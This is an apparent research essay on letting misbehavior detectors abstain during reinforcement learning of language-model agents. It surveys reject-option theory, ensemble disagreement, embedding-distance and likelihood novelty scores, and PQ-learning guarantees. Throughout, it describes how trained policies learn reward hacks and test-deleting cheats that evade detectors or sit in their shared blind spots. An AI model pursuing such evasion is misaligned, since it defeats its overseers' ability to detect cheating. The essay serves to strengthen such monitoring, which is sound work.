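Total cost is lowest at 74% coverage, the coverage given by the band from 0.1 to 0.6. Selective risk keeps falling as coverage drops further, so minimizing it alone would make the detector abstain too often. Selective risk also excludes cheating among the outputs the detector doesn't judge. At 74% coverage, the detector flags 118 of the 184 cheats, down from 148 when it never abstained, and leaves 54 unjudged. Whether this improves training depends on what happens to those 54.

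A designer may not know what an abstention costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases in which the limit is instead how many rejected inputs someone can process, as when a human reviewer can read only so many rollouts a day. Another designer may start from the highest error rate that training can tolerate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three formulations of the problem:

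- Set a cost for abstaining and minimize the total expected cost.
- Set a maximum selective risk and judge as many inputs as possible.
- Set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible.

They prove that all three formulations lead to the same strategy. The classifier gives its best verdict when that verdict's expected loss is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold and how they treat cases exactly at it. If the designer of the example detector asked for 80% coverage, the detector would abstain on all 100 rollouts that score 0.30 and on a random 100 of the 160 that score 0.15. So a designer can start from a cost, an error target or a review budget and still use the same ranking of rollouts.

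Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, adds that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how its reject (abstention) rate changes with the threshold. Counting abstentions requires no labels, so a designer could in principle estimate a detector's error rate on new, unlabeled rollouts. But the calculation relies on correct probabilities, and the detector's probabilities are likely to become inaccurate as the policy changes.

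### Ambiguity and novelty

A score near the middle can mean that the detector has seen many similar rollouts, about half of which involved cheating. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstention in such cases ambiguity rejection. The ambiguity can have causes that more training data of the same kind won't fix. One is missing information. For example, two agents may delete the same failing test and leave identical files behind, though one did it because the specification changed and the other to hide a bug. Another is a detector too simple to represent the true boundary between good and bad behavior.

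Novelty rejection means abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs. These inputs can appear because the policy changes during training. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that other sources include faulty sensors, gradual drift and situations that nobody thought to put in the training set.

A detector with a single input shows why the cost rule can deal with ambiguity and still miss novelty. Let x be some measured feature of a rollout. Suppose that half the training rollouts are honest, with x scattered around −2, and half are cheating, with x scattered around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A logistic detector fitted to plenty of such data gives

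p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

The band from 0.1 to 0.6 then covers values of x between about −0.55 and 0.10. The two groups overlap there, so these cases are ambiguous and the detector is right to abstain.

If training leads the policy to a new kind of cheating at x = −8, the detector gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, even though the training data contain almost nothing within several units of that point. That probability is more extreme than the one at x = −2, where the training data contain many honest rollouts. An honest but unusual rollout at x = +8 would get a probability just as close to 1 and receive the full penalty. No sensible confidence band would include either rollout. Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency detector, also a logistic regression, may have failed partly in this way.

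Novel rollouts don't always get extreme scores. If what is new about a rollout doesn't affect x, its score can land anywhere, and the detector abstains only if the score happens to land inside the band.

The cost rule is still correct in these cases. If half of all rollouts near x = −8 involve cheating, the true p is 0.5, and under the rule the detector should abstain. But the detector outputs p = 10⁻¹⁴, so the designer needs other evidence that this estimate is unreliable.

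### Rejectors that learn separately

One way to get other evidence is to train a second function, a rejector, that decides whether the detector should answer. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs. A separated rejector uses only the input and filters out unfamiliar cases before the detector runs. It works with any detector, but it typically catches only novelty because it has no information about where the detector makes mistakes. A dependent rejector also uses the detector's output, usually a measure of confidence, so it can catch ambiguity. An integrated rejector is part of the detector, which learns "abstain" as an additional answer. This can work best because both parts are trained toward the same goal, but it may require a new training algorithm.

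Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) argue in *Learning with Rejection* that abstaining whenever confidence falls below a threshold can be suboptimal, even on familiar data. If the detector's scores were the true probabilities, a threshold would be the best rule. But real detectors come from a limited family of functions, and even the best detector in the family can be confident on inputs it misclassifies.

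Their illustration has one input, which here could be the number of lines an agent changed in the test files. Suppose large edits are mostly cheating, medium edits are mostly honest, and the smallest edits, such as one changed digit, are evenly split between corrections and cheats. A detector limited to one cutoff does best by flagging the large edits. It is then most confident that the smallest edits are honest, because they lie farthest from the cutoff. If it abstained on every edit within some distance of the cutoff, it could not cover the smallest edits without also covering all the medium ones. A separate rejector can abstain on just the smallest edits by using its own line threshold.

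A designer could also find this problem by grouping rollouts by score and counting the cheats in each group, because each score in this example corresponds to one size of edit. With many inputs, different rollouts can share a score. Recalibrating the score can't separate them, but a learned rejector can if it has access to the features that distinguish them.

Cortes and colleagues train the detector and rejector together, with a loss of 1 for an error and c for an abstention, where c is below 1/2. This limit matches ab/(a + b) when both kinds of error have a loss of 1. Developers often already have a detector and don't want to retrain it. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) therefore also study a two-stage version, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the rejector learns. On three image datasets, this version consistently beat methods that score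 abstention as an extra class.

For a misbehavior detector, the main limitation is that the rejector depends on which examples have been labeled. The theory behind these methods assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. A rejector can learn that the detector is bad at one-digit edits if someone has labeled enough of them, but it can't learn from labels about a kind of cheating that no labeled rollout contains.

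### Abstaining where data are scarce

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* bases abstention on regret, the additional loss from not knowing the true relationship between inputs and labels. Its predictor uses all the models that remain plausible given the training data. For each input, it compares the expected loss of its own prediction with that of someone who knew which model was right, and abstains if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

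Suppose two rollouts both have an average score of 0.5, with a = 1 and b = 4 as before. For the first, every plausible detector gives 0.5. The best verdict is "bad", with an expected loss of 0.5, and knowing the right detector would not reduce that loss, so the regret is zero. For the second, half of the plausible detectors give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The best verdict again has an expected loss of 0.5. Someone who knew the right detector would answer "bad" if it gave 0.95 and "good" if it gave 0.05, with an average loss of 0.125, so the regret is 0.375. Chow's rule treats these rollouts identically, while a rule based on regret can judge the first and abstain on the second.

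The better behavior depends on why the detector abstains. If people label the unjudged outputs to train the detector, regret is the natural criterion because it measures the error that more data could fix. If the purpose is to keep doubtful penalties out of the reward, the detector has as much reason to abstain on an inherently ambiguous rollout as on an unfamiliar one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the two aims. When a designer limits both the total loss and the regret on judged inputs, the best score for deciding when to abstain is a weighted sum of irreducible uncertainty and regret, with at least half the weight on regret.

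The evidence for the regret rule in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* comes from simulated curve fitting, where the rule gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training examples, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the lack of data. Applying the regret rule to neural networks would require approximations, such as training several copies and measuring how much they disagree.

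A rule based on disagreement can also miss novel inputs. In the logistic example, suppose the plausible detectors have slopes from 3 to 5. At x = −8, they all give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, so they nearly agree and the regret is practically zero. The rule abstains where data are scarce only if some of the plausible models behave differently there. The lines and curves in the simulations grow further apart away from the data, but logistic detectors with slopes of the same sign give increasingly similar probabilities.

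### Thresholds for ambiguity and novelty

A designer can instead estimate novelty directly. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best rule when a known share of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The classifier should abstain when the sum of two terms exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. The first term is the expected loss of the best verdict if the input is familiar. The second is a multiple of the ratio of the input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution to its probability under the familiar one. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule of the same form.

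The rule is easier to read in terms of n, the probability that a given rollout is novel. Let d be the average cost of letting the detector's verdict stand on a novel rollout. If abstaining costs c either way, the detector should abstain when

(1 − n)R + nd > c

If R is close to zero, as it is for a very confident detector, this reduces to n > c/d.

To set d, the designer has to guess how often novel rollouts misbehave. If half of them do, the expected loss is 2 for passing one and 0.5 for flagging one. With c = 0.4, the detector should then withhold a "good" verdict when n exceeds 0.2, but a "bad" verdict only when n exceeds 0.8. If training favors cheats that escape detection, as the experiments suggest, novel rollouts with low scores may misbehave more than half the time, and the threshold for withholding a "good" verdict on them should be below 0.2.

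Franc, Prusa and Paplham show why a rule should use both quantities, using simulated data in which the unfamiliar inputs fall where the classifier is fairly confident. They require the classifier to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. A rule based on expected loss alone can't meet these targets. A rule based on the probability ratio alone meets them with a 15.7% error rate on accepted familiar inputs, and combining the two lowers the error rate to 13.3%. The simulation assumes that both distributions are known, but novelty scores for real detectors are estimates that vary in quality.

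Estimating n takes more than the detector's labeled data. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can reliably learn the best rule from familiar examples alone. Its method adds an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar examples. Reinforcement learning continually produces such a mixture as fresh rollouts. A designer could train a classifier to distinguish the detector's training data from the policy's current rollouts, use its output to estimate how novel each rollout is, and retrain it as the policy changes.

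The simplest rule has one threshold for ambiguity and another for novelty. The detector abstains if p lies between c/b and 1 − c/a, or if n exceeds c/d. With the example losses, it abstains on any rollout with p between 0.1 and 0.6. Outside that range, it abstains if n is above 0.2 for a rollout it would otherwise pass, or above 0.8 for one it would otherwise flag. This rule is slightly too permissive, because it passes or flags some rollouts that are both moderately ambiguous and moderately novel. For example, it passes a rollout with p = 0.08 and n = 0.1, although the expected loss is 0.49 for passing and 0.4 for abstaining. A designer who trusts both estimates can use the full sum, and one who doesn't can set the thresholds for passing a rollout somewhat lower.

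## Whether uncertainty scores notice the errors that training finds

The regret rule and the novelty threshold both need a number that rises when the detector is likely to be wrong. One option is to train several detectors and measure how much they disagree. Another is to measure how far a rollout lies from familiar data in the detector's embedding space, the space of internal vectors from which it computes its score. A third is to fit a generative model to the detector's training data and compute how unlikely the rollout is under that model.

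Most experiments that test these signals during training use reward models, which score the quality of outputs, rather than misbehavior detectors. A bad output that gets a high quality score in these experiments corresponds to a cheat that a detector misses. The experiments also use uncertainty to lower the reward, whereas a detector that can abstain would use it to withhold a verdict.

### Disagreement between detectors

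Suppose five detectors each miss a cheat with probability 0.2. All five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if their errors are independent, and with probability 0.2 if their errors coincide. In the middle row of this table, all five detectors miss one kind of cheat, which makes up a tenth of all cheats, and their errors on the rest are independent.

| Errors | Each detector misses | All five miss | Detectors disagree |
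|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| One shared blind spot | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Coinciding | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Testing the detectors one at a time gives the same miss rate in all three cases. Disagreement is a useful reason to abstain in the first case and uninformative in the third. In the second case, its usefulness depends on what the policy does. If training moves all the cheating to the shared blind spot, the share of cheating that every detector misses rises from 10% to 100%, and disagreement falls from 40% to zero. A designer watching only disagreement would think the detectors had become more reliable.

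### The dispute over reward-model ensembles

An early test of ensembles was encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy's score from a learned reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to define true quality, so that they could measure it, and to supply the preference labels. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on those labels, and in some experiments flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five members started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

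The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative, because one low score can pull the reward down. They first tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimization, even at n = 12,500, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it entirely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

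Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed more on optimized outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining ranked different samples highest out of 16 more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning continued.

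Disagreement among ensemble members gives some information about optimized outputs, especially if the members don't share pretraining. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, outputs selected by ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat the starting policy's outputs in 90% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

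Some reward hacks nevertheless raised the scores of every member of the ensemble, so disagreement among the members did not reveal them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpful dialogue, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Rewarding summaries for quality doubled their length, while rewarding them for factual consistency made them shorter, with fewer numbers.

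The explanation that Eisenstein and colleagues suggest is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A theorem about single classifiers points the same way. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a classifier built from ReLU units, a common piecewise-linear component of neural networks, becomes almost certain of its answer if the input moves far enough from the data in nearly any direction. Along a straight line away from the data, such a network eventually behaves like a linear function, much as the logistic detector did at x = −8. (Language models rescale their activations at each layer, so the proof doesn't carry over to them directly.)

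Shared pretraining can't explain Coste and colleagues' more optimistic result, because all their ensembles were the weaker kind, whose members share pretraining. The labels are a more likely reason. Human preference data contain systematic biases, such as a slight bias toward longer summaries, and every reward model trained on the data can learn them. In the synthetic setup, the large reward model defined true quality, so an output that exploited a bias shared by the large model and the five smaller ones counted as good. Randomly flipped labels are also less likely than a systematic bias to push every ensemble member toward the same mistake.

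The amount of optimization differed too. Best-of-12,500 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8.4, and reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty and saw the clearest hacking in those runs. They also found more hacking when PaLM 2, a separate language model, compared the outputs than when a larger reward model trained on the same preference data compared them. A designer who tests an ensemble with a judge trained on the same labels may likewise miss errors that the ensemble and the judge share.

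For a misbehavior detector, taking the minimum reward means taking the highest misbehavior score, or flagging a rollout if any member flags it. Five independent members with false-positive rates of 5% would together flag 22.6% of honest rollouts. Abstaining when the members split would spare most of those rollouts the full penalty if κ is smaller than λ. Abstention has this advantage over worst-case scoring only when the members' errors differ.

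### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the shared blind spot a mathematical form. Suppose there are J judges, and judge j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent and the individual errors all have the same variance, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

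expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Adding judges reduces the individual part of the error but not the shared part, Var(c), which does not appear in the disagreement. The judges' average can therefore be accurate even when they disagree widely, and judges who agree closely can all be wrong.

A better statistic would not solve this. If every judge gives an output a quality score of 0.9, the true quality could be 0.9 with no error, or 0.2 with a shared error of 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that different combinations of true quality and shared error can produce exactly the same scores. Separating true quality from shared error requires further assumptions or outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer.

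How many judges is an ensemble really worth? If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then J judges reduce the variance of the average error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5 for panels of four, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate used a held-out judge in place of true quality, and random noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the others. The real number could therefore be higher.

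Ensembles still helped a little in a second test, where judges chose among 32 candidate answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and the answers could be checked exactly. Panels of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, and they overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less. No weighting scheme clearly beat the plain average. However, the model that generated the answers was weak, and only 41% of the problems had any correct candidate.

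### Uncertainty from a single detector

Running several large detectors on every rollout is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute an uncertainty from one reward model's last layer. Let e be the embedding of an output, and let eᵢ be the embeddings of the training examples. The uncertainty is

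u = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = εI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here b is a constant that depends on the training data and the desired confidence level, and ε is a small constant that makes M invertible. The uncertainty is large when an output relies on directions that seldom appear in the training examples. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, and the squared training values sum to 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second. Ignoring ε, an output at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.01b and one at (0, 1) has 0.1b.

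Zhang and colleagues logged this quantity while training a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, treating a 13-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. On both datasets, the quantity rose as the gap between estimated and true reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap poorly on the summarization data, and adding two more models didn't fix that. The small size of the ensemble's models probably caused part of the failure.

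An abstention rule requires a score that picks out the bad rollouts at each training step, and a score can rise over the course of training without doing that. Some indirect evidence suggests that Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty score does pick them out. When they subtracted it from each output's reward, the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO in 50% of summarization comparisons and lost in 30%. On dialogue, it won 33.5% and lost 27%.

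The formula measures how well the training data covered a direction, but the detector can still be wrong about that direction. Suppose every cheat in the training data involved a large edit, while honest edits came in all sizes. The detector may learn to treat small edits as honest. Because the training data covers small edits well, a small cheating edit can get both a low misbehavior score and a low uncertainty.

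The most systematic comparison of such methods is *RewardUQ* (2026). It covers four:

- several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- several low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of added weights that change all the model's layers
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the score varies
- a Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty has almost the same form as the formula above

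Each method gives an interval around each output's reward. A preference between two outputs counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap, and the main ranking credits confident correct preferences and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small scoring networks on one dataset.

The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model frozen improved substantially when that model had already been trained to model rewards. Gains leveled off for larger models, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. For a misbehavior detector, this suggests improving the representation before choosing an uncertainty formula. But all the tests used fixed preference datasets, so the rankings could change once a policy starts optimizing against the detector.

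### Distance from familiar outputs

The usual measure of distance in embedding space is the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding s and familiar data with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a move of 10 units gives a distance of 1 along the first feature and 10 along the second.

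Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used this distance to detect reward hacking during training. Their reward model has an information bottleneck, a compressed internal representation trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard other information about the input. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of outputs that the policy produced before reinforcement learning. They counted a later output as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution.

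As policies trained against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Reward-hacked outputs had much larger distances than normal ones across four language models and fifteen datasets. In a harmlessness test with Llama2-7B, a policy trained with the bottleneck reward model and a penalty on this distance won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained with the bottleneck reward model alone, and lost 16.3%.

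Two details limit what this implies for misbehavior detectors. First, GPT-4 identified the hacked outputs using a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the experiments don't show that unknown kinds of hacking are outliers too. Second, the result depended on the bottleneck. In the embedding space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, so we can't assume the distance would work as well in an ordinary detector.

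Compression could also hide a new kind of cheating if the feature that distinguishes it was irrelevant to the original labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this problem in an image classifier trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks. They tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs, and its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped. Likewise, training a detector to separate repaired code from deleted tests does not require it to represent what distinguishes a repair from another kind of cheating.

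Even when the embeddings contain the information needed to detect novel inputs, a distance may give it too little weight. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, Li and colleagues kept only the embedding directions that best separated familiar images from a chosen set of novel ones. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of novel images could worsen detection of others, so a designer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

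*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 settings with images, text and documents. A classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and novel data separated them with an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00. No method that learned from familiar data alone closed the gap. This favors the novelty classifier suggested earlier, since it learns from the policy's current rollouts. But it would pick up every change in the policy, including honest improvement.

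On one document benchmark in the same audit, a distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The supposedly novel class was one the model had trained on, and its examples were in the reference data. When Balachandran removed the class and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911. A designer could make the same mistake during reinforcement learning by adding recent rollouts to the reference data to keep up with the policy. Any undetected cheats among them would then make later cheats of the same kind look ordinary.

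### Likelihood under a model of the training data

A generative model of the detector's training data can help flag novel inputs by assigning them low probability, but it can miss some of them. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that generative models of images can assign higher likelihood to pictures from a different dataset than to pictures like those they were trained on. The same approach can also be applied token by token, by checking whether a reference model would plausibly have produced each one.

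This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a rollout has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical rollout's squared distance from the center is about 100. A rollout that is exactly average on every feature sits at the center, where the density is highest, and its log-likelihood is about 50 higher than a typical rollout's. Yet random samples essentially never land near the center, because the region around it occupies so little of the space.

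In text, the equivalent could be a bland or repetitive output made of highly predictable words. If a policy drifted toward such outputs, their likelihood would rise as they became less like the training data. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones would catch the rollout in this example, since its squared distance is about seven standard deviations below the typical value. It would not catch a cheat whose likelihood falls in the normal range. Li and colleagues conclude that generative models have their own limitations and don't provide a principled fix for novelty detection.

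### Natural novelty and selected outputs

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks test natural novelty. Their designers hold out a class of images or bring in a different dataset, but they don't choose individual examples for their ability to evade the detector. Training against a detector, however, favors cheats that the detector misses. If the uncertainty score also affects the reward, training favors cheats that get low uncertainty scores too.

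Suppose a novelty score catches 90% of cheats on a benchmark, and the policy starts with the same mix of cheats. If each stage of training doubles the ratio of uncaught to caught kinds, that ratio goes from 1:9 to 32:9 after five stages. The score then catches only 22% of the policy's cheats, even though it still catches and misses the same kinds. The benchmark result would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to the score's catch rate at the end of training.

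Tests inside a training loop are therefore better evidence than benchmark scores, and the best of them are fairly encouraging. Zhang and colleagues also built their uncertainty into a training objective that optimizes for the worst reward within a confidence region. Uncertainty then stayed stable and true reward stayed high, while ordinary PPO overoptimized. Miao and colleagues likewise found that penalizing distance kept outliers rare and that the outputs did better in GPT-4's comparisons. In both cases a separate measure of quality improved, so the policies had not merely learned to lower the uncertainty score. But these were preference tasks with policies of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither study used a cheating detector's output as a penalty.

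Different uncertainty signals can also conflict during training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, varying how strongly each was constrained to stay near its starting model. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models. The most constrained version produced outputs closest to the reward models' training data, yet it had the highest disagreement and the most reward hacking by the paper's measure. Ranking the three versions by distance would therefore have put them in the wrong order. This is weak evidence because there were only three versions. The measure of hacking is also doubtful, because the gap between estimated and true reward was mostly negative, which by the paper's definition means that the estimated reward had fallen behind the true one.

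## What abstention can guarantee when the policy chooses the test cases

Experiments show how uncertainty scores behave in particular training runs, while learning theory can bound a detector's errors in every possible run, including one in which the policy finds the detector's weakest point. The bound depends largely on when the designer decides which outputs the detector will abstain on.

### One mistake, repeated

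Suppose a designer fixes the detector and its region of abstention before training starts. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that a single mistake outside that region is enough to defeat the detector, because an adversary can keep repeating the input that caused it. A detector that errs on 1% of the starting policy's rollouts can end up wrong about every rollout. Abstaining more often doesn't solve the problem. If the detector abstains on 20% of outputs and errs on 0.1% of the rest, the policy can still learn to produce only outputs that the detector misjudges.

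A policy in training is a little weaker than this adversary because it chooses its outputs but not its tasks. To make the detector wrong every time, it needs, for each task, a cheat that the detector misses. One general-purpose trick can be enough, as Egashira and colleagues showed by planting a word that made their verifier accept any answer.

### Choosing the region after seeing the rollouts

But the repetition is itself evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019. Scans showing COVID-19 might each look normal to it, but a dense new cluster of similar scans is suspicious. A detector can use this evidence only if it sees the unlabeled new cases before deciding where to abstain.

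Their algorithm, Rejectron, does this using n labeled examples and n unlabeled new ones, which here are the policy's current rollouts. It also needs a class of possible detectors, such as all linear rules, and assumes that one of them is always right.

1. Train a detector h on the labeled rollouts.
2. Search the class for an alternative detector g that fits the labels as well as h does but disagrees with h on as many current rollouts as possible. The score of g is the share of current rollouts that h still judges and on which the two disagree, minus W times the share of labeled rollouts on which they disagree.
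3. If the best score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, abstain wherever g and h disagree, and return to step 2.

The weight W is n + 1, so a disagreement on even one labeled rollout outweighs anything g could gain on all the current ones.

Intervals on a line make the steps easy to follow. Let x be the number of lines an agent changed in the test files, from 0 to 100, and suppose that cheating, if there is any, fills one unknown interval. People have labeled 1,000 rollouts and found them all honest. These rollouts include every value of x except those in three gaps, at 30–35, 60–70 and 85–90. The detector h therefore never flags anything. Of the policy's 1,000 current rollouts, 500 fall in the gaps. With ε at 5%, the algorithm runs like this:

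| Round | Alternative detector flags | Labeled rollouts there | Current rollouts there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–70 | 0 | 400 | Abstain on 60–70 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 0 | 80 | Abstain on 30–35 |
| 3 | 85–90 | 0 | 20 | Stop |

The detector now judges 520 rollouts and passes them all. Any cheating must lie inside a single gap, so it either falls where the detector abstains or amounts to at most 20 rollouts, 2% of the total. The designer knows this without seeing any examples of cheating.

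The general proof relies on the correct rule being in the class and fitting every label, so it is always available as an alternative detector. If h still misjudged more than ε of the current rollouts, the correct rule would score above ε and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than ε of the current rollouts, so with ε at 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds.

A designer could abstain on every gap between labeled rollouts if there were only one feature, but with many features almost every new rollout falls in such a gap. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that abstaining wherever the labels don't determine the answer can mean abstaining on everything, even when the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. The designer can use the current rollouts to see which gaps matter.

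Goldwasser and colleagues also describe an unsupervised version that looks for pairs of detectors that agree on the old rollouts and disagree on the current ones. It needs no labels and works with a detector that someone else has trained, but it may abstain unnecessarily. In one test on handwritten letters, most of the examples it rejected were ones that an adversary had repeated. In another, after training on lower-case letters, most were capitals. They caution against the simpler method of training one classifier to tell old cases from new, which resembles the novelty classifier suggested earlier. That classifier can miss a dense cluster of new cases close to old ones if it is too simple to separate them.

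### The guarantee and its price

Let P be the distribution of the labeled rollouts and Q the distribution of the policy's current ones. PQ learning, the framework that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, requires few errors on Q and few abstentions on P. Rejectron achieves both. With probability at least 1 − δ, it misjudges at most 2ε* of new rollouts from Q and abstains on at most ε* of those from P, where

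ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of detectors can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.

Up to logarithmic factors, ε* shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, ε* is 13% for 10,000 labeled rollouts and 1.5% for a million. Ordinary learning has a smaller error, of order d/n, but it requires P and Q to be the same. For some classes, no PQ learner can improve on the order √(d/n), however many unlabeled rollouts it is given.

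The error here is a share of all new rollouts, including those on which the detector abstains. If the detector misjudges 3% of all rollouts but judges only 10% of them, its selective risk (the error rate among judged rollouts) is 30%.

PQ learning limits abstention on the old distribution because no method could promise to judge most of an arbitrary new one. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove about the new distribution is

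abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the detector abstains on 1% of old rollouts and the distance is 0.3, it abstains on at most 31% of new ones. If the distance is 0.99, it could abstain on all of them.

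Reinforcement learning can easily produce the second case. A weak KL penalty does little to discourage an output from going from 1% of attempts to nearly all of them, and that change moves the distance to about 0.99. Such a detector can then meet its error guarantee by abstaining on almost every output.

If the detector abstains on 1% of old rollouts, then at most 5% of new rollouts can be outputs it abstains on that training has made no more than five times as common. Most of a large rise in abstention must therefore come from outputs that training has made much more common, and the designer most needs labels for those outputs.

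Kalai and Kanade improve the guarantee by giving each abstention a fixed cost c, as in the cost rule, and each error a cost of 1. Their algorithm considers every detector in the class that fits the labels, works out the loss on the current rollouts if that detector were the correct one, and chooses abstentions to make the worst of these losses as small as possible. In the interval example with c = 0.1, it would also abstain on the 20 rollouts between 85 and 90, because that costs 2 and rules out a possible loss of 20. On average, the loss per rollout is at most

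c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

The second term has the faster d/n rate. Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) barrier by minimizing loss on the current rollouts directly, without separately limiting abstentions on the old distribution. That objective suits a training penalty because the policy won't be trained on the old rollouts again. When the two distributions don't overlap, the bound is c plus a small term, so the detector does little worse than one that always abstains, but it may not do any better.

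Both algorithms also rely on a routine that finds the best-fitting detector in a class, which can be computationally hard even for simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) reduced this problem for linear rules by giving the first complete PQ algorithms for them that scale well with the number of features. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error on judged new cases by roughly the training error divided by the abstention rate the designer will accept on old ones. A detector with a training error of 0.1% that may abstain on 5% of old rollouts would misjudge at most about 2% of new ones, plus a term for the error of the best rule in the class on both distributions.

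### Conformal calibration

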